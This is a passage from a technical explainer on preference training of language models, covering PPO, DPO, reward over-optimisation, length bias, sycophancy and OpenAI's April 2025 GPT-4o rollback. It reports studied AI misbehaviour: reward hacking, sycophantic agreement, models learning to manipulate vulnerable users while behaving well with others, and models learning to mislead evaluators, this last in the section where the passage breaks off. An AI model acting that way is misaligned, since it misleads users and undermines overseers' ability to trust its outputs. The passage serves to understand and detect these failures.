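where clipping replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. With an advantage of 0.3, raising the token's probability increases the objective until it reaches 0.12. Beyond that the clipped quantity is the smaller one and stays constant, so this token gives no reason to go further. If updates on other tokens happen to have pushed it down to 0.05, the unclipped quantity is smaller, and the objective still pulls it back up. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive to reduce its probability ends at 0.08.

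The clip matters because the advantages are calculated for the old policy's answers and become less accurate as the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Reusing each batch for several passes without a limit scored −0.39. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best of several KL penalties scored 0.74. The risk is lower for a language model trained with one pass per batch, as InstructGPT was. For the first group of answers in each batch, the policy has not yet changed, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the clip has no effect.

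Clipping compares the policy with the version that wrote the current batch, so the range it allows moves with every update. A token's probability can rise by a fifth each time, from 0.10 to 0.62 in ten updates, without exceeding the limit. Only the KL penalty compares the policy with the starting model and so penalizes this accumulated drift.

### Direct preference optimisation

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that developers can aim at the same solution without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the rearranged formula above:

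*r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*)) + β ln Z.

Read from right to left, it turns any policy into a reward, namely the one for which that policy would be the best response. The obstacle is Z, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and β ln Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the formula into the ordinary reward-model loss gives

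loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))).

Every quantity in it is a probability that the policy or the starting model gives to a recorded answer. The three-answer example confirms that this works. With β = 1, answer 3 went from 0.20 to 0.529, a log ratio of 0.97, and answer 1 went from 0.50 to 0.179, a log ratio of −1.03. The log ratios differ by 2.00, which equals the gap between the two answers' rewards.

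Training begins with the policy equal to the starting model, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Each step raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the largest updates for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL penalty as implicit in the comparison with the starting model.

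β is a weaker control than it appears, though. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single rater, so there is no opposing vote to stop the gap between the chosen and rejected answers from growing. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of β, so developers also have to limit how long they train. The loss can also fall when the chosen answer becomes less probable. If its probability halves while the rejected answer's drops to a quarter of its earlier value, the loss improves, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has compared.

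Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's version to the human-written one 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. When people compared the two methods' Reddit summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned concision and 47% when they did not, so a small change in wording changed which method came out ahead. For dialogue, the researchers had no working PPO model to compare with. They tried a public one, but found no prompt or sampling setting that made it beat a base model with 2.8 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that DPO can match PPO on small models with much less computation, and weaker evidence that it is better.

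### What is lost without fresh answers

DPO and PPO share an exact solution, but with limited data they can produce different policies, because PPO trains on answers the policy writes during training, while ordinary DPO trains on pairs collected beforehand. Suppose that partway through training the policy starts adding an invented citation to every answer. Under PPO, the reward model scores those answers, and if the scores are low, the policy learns to stop. Under DPO, if none of the pairs contains an invented citation, the loss gives no direct signal against the habit. PPO can also train on prompts without any comparisons, whereas DPO needs a labelled pair for each prompt.

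Fresh answers help only as far as the reward model judges them correctly, and it was also trained on older answers. To test whether new human comparisons help, Ziegler and colleagues trained two sets of policies with PPO. For one set, raters kept comparing the latest policy's answers, and the researchers kept refitting the reward model. For the other, raters compared only the starting model's answers. When each policy used 60,000 labels, raters preferred the first approach's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). The two approaches did about equally well at continuing text in a given style. The summary results are noisy, since the first approach's Reddit policy lost to one trained on half as many labels. The difference between the tasks still makes sense, because a policy can learn a tone with few changes but has to change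 more to summarise well.

Continuous collection was also hard to run. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time the team identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, collecting comparisons, training, and then collecting more on the new policy's answers. A team using DPO can do the same by sampling pairs from its current policy, having people or a language model compare them, running DPO and repeating. This provides much of what a fixed dataset lacks, but the team has to pay for new labels in every round.

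### Which method developers choose

DPO suits a team that has a fixed set of comparisons and limited hardware. It needs two models instead of four and generates no text during training, which makes it convenient for running many experiments. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra resources when a developer has a reward that stays reliable on new answers and enough compute to generate those answers in large numbers.

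The two also work in sequence. The open Tülu 3 recipe from 2024 used DPO for its preference stage, then a short run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Lambert describes the preference pairs as on-policy and says the DPO stage mainly made the model better at chatting, while also improving the skills learned during fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 put much more of its training into reinforcement learning.

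PPO has lost ground to simpler reinforcement learning methods that drop the value model, a large network that also has to be trained. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with their average. PPO's clip has lasted longer than its value model, although *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing the clip too.

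By 2026, several published recipes had added another stage. Developers first train separate specialist models, for instance in coding or mathematics, with fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. This technique is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation and, like PPO, it trains on what the model currently writes. Lambert credits MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, with the first technical report on it, and counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Lambert stresses that recipes still vary widely, and the companies behind the most capable closed models do not publish theirs in full.

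### What InstructGPT gained

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on requests from customers whose prompts had not appeared in training. Raters compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. They preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the baseline more often than they preferred the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Customers had written these requests for InstructGPT, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so OpenAI repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3 and found no significant change in the results. Raters who had produced none of the training data gave similar verdicts.

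Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of direct comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. These figures include the benefit of supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning better measures what human comparisons added.

Some of the improvement was in accuracy. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. That advantage disappeared without the instruction, and when the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It tended to follow bad instructions as well as good ones, as one would expect after raters had put helpfulness first in the training data.

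### What it cost on other tasks

The same training made the model worse at several standard tests. These are the scores of the 175-billion models when the prompt contained no worked examples, with higher numbers being better:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (passages that require counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
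| Translation, French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax. The final column shows results for their solution, which the released InstructGPT models used. They continued next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining text alongside the PPO updates, with eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote. This doubled the training time and made little difference to raters' preferences. It recovered most of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and translation but very little on DROP, where supervised fine-tuning alone had lowered scores almost as much as the full procedure. With worked examples in the prompt, the resulting model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points of it on DROP.

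The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to where it started. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they measured the distance from the original GPT-3 and raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. A likely reason is that the penalty measures change only on the policy's answers to the training prompts. Few of those prompts resembled the tests, so the model could lose the skills being tested with little increase in KL divergence.

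## Telling when the reward has been over-optimised

The KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting point, but the training objective doesn't show when moving further has stopped helping. Over-optimisation means training so hard on a proxy reward, here the reward model's score, that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. It happens because the reward model overrates some answers, and training makes those more probable along with the answers that deserve their high scores. Stronger optimisation turns up more of the overrated answers.

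Suppose the score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, and the other point is error. Choosing higher scores still improves quality, but at half the rate the scores suggest. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as training continues. They often do, because the policy starts producing answers unlike any that raters compared. For example, if longer answers were better across the lengths that raters compared, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

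### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, shows over-optimisation without training the policy, and a larger n optimises the reward harder. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, picking the best of 64 answers beat reinforcement learning, though it required generating 64 answers for each one used.

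The KL divergence between the chosen answers and the policy's ordinary ones has an exact formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let *u* be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n × *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln *u*). The winning *u* is the highest of n uniform random draws between 0 and 1, so the average of ln *u* is −1/n and the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The reward model doesn't appear in the formula, so the divergence is the same whether the reward model is good or useless.

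A developer can estimate best-of-n results for many values of n from a single batch of N answers. The developer ranks the answers from the lowest score to the highest. In a random draw of n answers, the answer with rank *k* is the highest-scoring one with probability C(*k* − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Weighting each answer's true quality by this probability and adding the results gives the average quality of best-of-n. With four answers and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

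### Measuring the fall in true quality

Asking people to rate answers at every point along such a curve would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

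The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Scores on a single prompt are erratic, and the gold model also makes mistakes. It gave 0.55 to an answer about potholes that the proxy ranked best out of 30,000.

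Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed smooth curves. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n: *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d* × (α − β ln *d*).

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Each method has its own values of α and β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

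To find the peak for best-of-n, set the slope, α − 2β*d*, to zero. This gives *d* = α/2β and a gain of α²/4β. The constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are illustrative and do not come from the experiment, put the peak at *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
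| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen answers already provide 79% of the largest possible gain, and getting the rest takes nearly 90 times as many.

For reinforcement learning, quality peaks where ln *d* = α/β − 1, and the gain there is β*d*. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training.

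Larger proxies had lower values of β in the experiment, while α for reinforcement learning was about the same at every size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no gain, whereas using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

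Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so knowing a safe distance for one method helps little in choosing one for the other. The methods looked more similar when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the model that labelled its data, not the mistakes real raters make. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors that made the proxies look safer than they were.

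### Later tests of the curves

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's choices. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

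Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. They argue that M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases.

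The tests used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, ln M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The square root fitted clearly better than ln M for the larger proxies. Under either fit, each tenfold increase in data adds no more to the peak gain than the previous one, and the KL divergence that the data can support grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The tests covered best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, and involved no policy training or human labels.

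In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as judges to choose between pairs of newly written stories, trained policies on the choices with DPO, and rated the results with a larger gold judge trained on Reddit votes. Judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were already larger than the policy.

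Policy size mattered more here than in the 2022 experiment. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two smallest policies were still near their best when the recorded runs ended, at about step 460. The results need not conflict, because Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence rather than training step. Still, a stopping step that suits a small policy may be much too late for a large one.

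### Warning signs during training

Developers who train on real preferences have no gold model, so they need a measure of quality that training does not use. They can save the policy at regular intervals and have each version answer the same set of new prompts. People, or a stronger judge not used in training, then compare those answers with an earlier version's. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the win rate stalls, the policy is at or near its peak quality, and if the win rate falls, the policy has passed that peak.

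This takes a fair number of comparisons. With 400, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be chance. Raychev and colleagues rechecked their main result with a different judge on 80 pairs. Verdict-only judges won 42 of them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 42% to 63%, too wide to show whether they win more than half the time.

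Someone should also read the answers. In one of the same experiments, the gold judge, which compared stories two at a time, gave its highest rating to a version of the policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line.

Rising KL divergence is a reason to check more often, but no single value marks the limit. In 2022, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats, in tasks such as summarisation, before true quality began to fall. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), much smaller models collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. Plotting fresh ratings against KL divergence for the run in question is more informative. If the divergence keeps rising and the ratings do not, further optimisation is not improving quality.

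Answer length is the easiest sign to track, since it needs no raters. Longer answers are sometimes better, so developers should also compare answers of similar length before and after training. If the improvement disappears, most of it came from length.

### Length as a shortcut

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, made this comparison on three datasets, using a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO. Training raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT's questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 in general conversations. The researchers grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. Gains within groups made up only 2% of the total on WebGPT, 53% on the technical questions and 27% on the conversations, and the rest came from writing longer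 answers. The 2% is a rough figure because few of WebGPT's answers from before and after training were of similar length, but a more restrained run with more overlap still gave only 15%.

They then threw away the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's about as often as they preferred those from ordinary RLHF:

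| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A preference for long answers among the simulated raters may explain part of this result, but not all of it. On WebGPT and in conversations, the longest of eight answers did worse than answers from the policy trained for length, even though it was longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stopped the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length reward gave win rates of only 53% and 51% on those two datasets. The experiment shows that a good win rate over the starting model is weak evidence that a reward model has learned much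 about quality.

Developers have since tried to remove the bias towards long answers, and have sometimes overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers with short and long versions of right ones. An unbiased model would pick the right answer equally often in either version, but none of the five did. The oldest favoured long answers, while several of the newer, stronger models penalised them and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long right one.

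Penalising length can also replace one problem with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident in its wording and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so that test alone would not have revealed these problems.

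Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference training and found that none had enough evidence to show it removed the bias without introducing another. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward, by training or best-of-n, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the policies' outputs.

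### How far the remedies help

A stronger KL penalty mostly delays over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The proxy score at a given distance was higher with a penalty, which made it more misleading. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty's weight, WebGPT answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but on all three datasets the new answers won only 43 to 45% of comparisons with answers from the ordinary run. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty settings and got the best gold ratings with the weakest. In theory, a penalty can fail completely if the proxy scores for a few answers are enormously wrong, because the policy can then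 gain a lot of proxy reward while hardly moving.

Early stopping works if the developer can find the peak. In Raychev and colleagues' matched runs, the final policy's rating averaged 60 points below the run's peak with verdict-only judges and 130 points below with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point lead means winning about 68% of comparisons. Some of the apparent drop is luck, because the peak is the highest of about 47 noisy ratings. A developer who picks the highest-rated version should rate it again on new prompts before reporting how good it is.

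Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that if one model overrates an answer, the others will not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supported their use, based on results with a gold model in place of people. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human comparisons and found several real forms of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain the difference. If the models' errors average out to zero, the shortfall in true reward shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so using four times as many models halves it. Adding models does not remove a bias that they all share.

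Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share such biases. Using different judges may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on the combined judgement of several language models. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy on school mathematics fell.

Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly, because they train the reward model on the answers the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to repeated rounds, assuming that each round starts from the previous round's policy and that a new reward model restores the original α and β. Under those assumptions, the peak gain after *k* rounds is *k* times the gain from one.

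Wolf and colleagues found much less than that over four rounds of simulated RLHF, with a 410-million-parameter policy and 1,000 new comparisons per round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, partly because this gave it more data, but new comparisons helped even at a fixed dataset size. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one, although combining them became more useful when the reward models were larger.

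The best results came from restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model and training it against the improved reward model. When a round continued from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even with newer reward models. A team that finds it has trained too far should therefore go back to the starting model, or to a version saved before the ratings fell, and train from there using the new comparisons.

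## Detecting what raters reward by mistake

Raters sometimes choose the worse answer. They may like an answer that agrees with them, or lack the time or knowledge to find its errors. Training on their choices can teach the policy to agree, or to make mistakes that are hard to spot, even when the reward model predicts raters perfectly. Fresh human comparisons expose over-optimisation, which starts where the reward model stops predicting raters correctly, but they can miss this failure because the people making them have the same weaknesses. To detect it, developers need an independent way of knowing which answers are right.

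### Sycophancy in assistants and in preference data

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When asked to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, the assistants were warmer about the same text if the user said they liked it and harsher if the user said they disliked it. In another test, the researchers responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

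All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the same tendency in raters' choices. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using those features correctly predicted the raters' choices on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

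They also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, perhaps partly because it rewarded explanations, which is reasonable. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they lost 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the raters could not look anything up and each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096.

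Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it does not by itself show that raters are wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the winning answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

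| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was usually weak, and often strongest when agreement was justified. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts. There, answers that agreed with the user won much more often when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, which collected comparisons from annotators in five countries, agreeing slightly lowered an answer's chances of winning.

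People who rate answers to their own prompts may believe a mistake in the prompt and so prefer an answer that repeats it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that such raters produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

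### How training enlarges a small bias

The formula for the best possible policy shows how much a slight preference for agreement can matter. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Because the best policy weights each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β),

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of exp(*r*/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(*r*/β) over correcting answers).

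Both averages give more weight to answers that the starting model was more likely to write. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement becomes more common exactly when the first average is larger than the second.

Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 4, and agreeing answers all score 0.05 more than corrections. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means raters choose agreement in only 51.2% of comparisons. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds rise by a factor of exp(2.5), or 12.2, and the best policy agrees 75% of the time. Actual training usually stops well short of the best policy, so 75% is an upper limit. Distinguishing 51.2% from an even split with reasonable confidence would take about 6,400 comparisons, so a developer could easily overlook a bias of this size.

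The exponential also gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeable answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy under strong optimisation, even if corrections score better on average.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. One reward model can therefore make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others, which may help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results. In their study, best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward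 model reduced two of the three measures of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning raised two of them.

### Sycophancy that does not come from raters

Some sycophancy is present before preference training begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on checkpoints from different training stages of three open models, giving nine model-test pairs. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine pairs, by an average of 4.2 points.

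*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in OLMo 3, one of the same three models. The rate at which it gave up a correct multiple-choice answer under pressure rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage. The increase came from how the developers labelled the data, not from human raters. For half of the pairs, they had treated a large model's answer as better than a small model's, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, while reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. The pairs contained no obvious examples of the behaviour, and removing up to 60,000 suspicious ones made little difference, so reading the data would not have revealed the problem.

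Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy fell slightly during the preference stage of Tülu 3, whose pairs came from a wider mix of models. Yang and colleagues also measured a fall on two of their three tests, but on the third, agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. The two teams disagree about how much sycophancy rose in OLMo 3, where Yang and colleagues measured an increase from 60.5% to 63.8% using open questions on mathematics and medicine. Part of such disagreement may come from how sycophancy is measured. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers fails to separate how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training mostly changes the second.

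Replacing raters with a language model does not remove the problem either. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for "social harmony", the rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. They trained a small model on rubrics for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement, and on rubrics for the opposite values. Training on the first set led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for the second. The difference is modest, but the first set produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values.

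### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update got through testing.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the votes probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment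 and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the votes.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users in a live trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company weighed the good results against the testers' vague doubts and released the update because users had responded well.

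The live trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. These depend on the same kind of judgement that the new reward had trained the model to score well on.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

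Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It promised to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the live trial looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users.

Later research supports the suspicion about votes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations with Claude received thumbs-up votes at an above-average rate when they had a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. In experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the model behind them more. Williams and Carroll trained models on feedback from simulated users in *On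 Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem.

Memory is also worth testing separately. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

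### Answers that raters cannot check

Raters can also reward a wrong answer simply because they cannot find the mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a hard problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could write tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

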